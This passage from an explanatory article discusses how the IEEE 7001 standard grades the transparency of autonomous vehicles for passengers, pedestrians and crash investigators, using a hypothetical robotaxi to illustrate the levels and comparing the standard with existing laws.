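The British rows describe powers that will matter fully only once the government has brought the system into operation.

Giving regulators and investigators the strongest powers makes sense, because they have the expertise to check the answers they get. But someone injured in a crash then depends on whether they investigate and how much they publish. A public summary of the cause would help the injured person without exposing the company's source code.

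### A standard that grades transparency by audience

None of these laws sets out what a good explanation would be for each person who needs one. The technical standard IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, comes closer. The engineering association IEEE published it in 2022, and Louise Dennis, one of the researchers behind the RoTRA traffic-rule adviser, helped develop it.

The standard defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the recipient. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a system can score well for users and badly for bystanders.

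A robotaxi might have the operator's name on its doors, a recorder that stores the events on the European list, and an app with a guide to how the vehicle behaves. For passengers, who count as users, the guide would reach about Level 1. Level 2 requires interactive material that lets passengers rehearse situations. Level 3 requires a function that answers "Why did you just do that?", and Level 4 also requires answers to "What would you do if...?" Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to what the passenger needs. The voice in the Oxford simulator explained the car's actions throughout the ride but did not adapt to the listener, so it would not reach Level 5.

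For a pedestrian, the standard starts with basic matters, such as whether she can tell that the vehicle is autonomous and that it may be collecting data about her. The name on the doors and some visible notices might place a robotaxi near the bottom of the standard's scale. She may not be able to use more information than that in the few seconds before she crosses.

The investigators' scale starts with recordings of what the system sensed and did, and its higher levels add the system's decisions and the reasons for them. The robotaxi would again score low, because its recorder stores that an emergency manoeuvre began but not why. If it also stored "braked for a person, 18 metres ahead", an investigator with the video could see within minutes that the system had mistaken a bin bag for a person. A reason written by a neural network would also have to reflect what actually caused the decision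 to meet the standard's definition of transparency.

IEEE 7001 is voluntary. None of the AI Act, the GDPR, Regulation 2022/1426, UN Regulation 185 or the British Act requires it. But organisations can use it to specify the transparency they want before a system is built, or to assess an existing system. A city contracting for a robotaxi service could therefore demand a high level of transparency for investigators and a modest level for bystanders, without waiting for the law to change.
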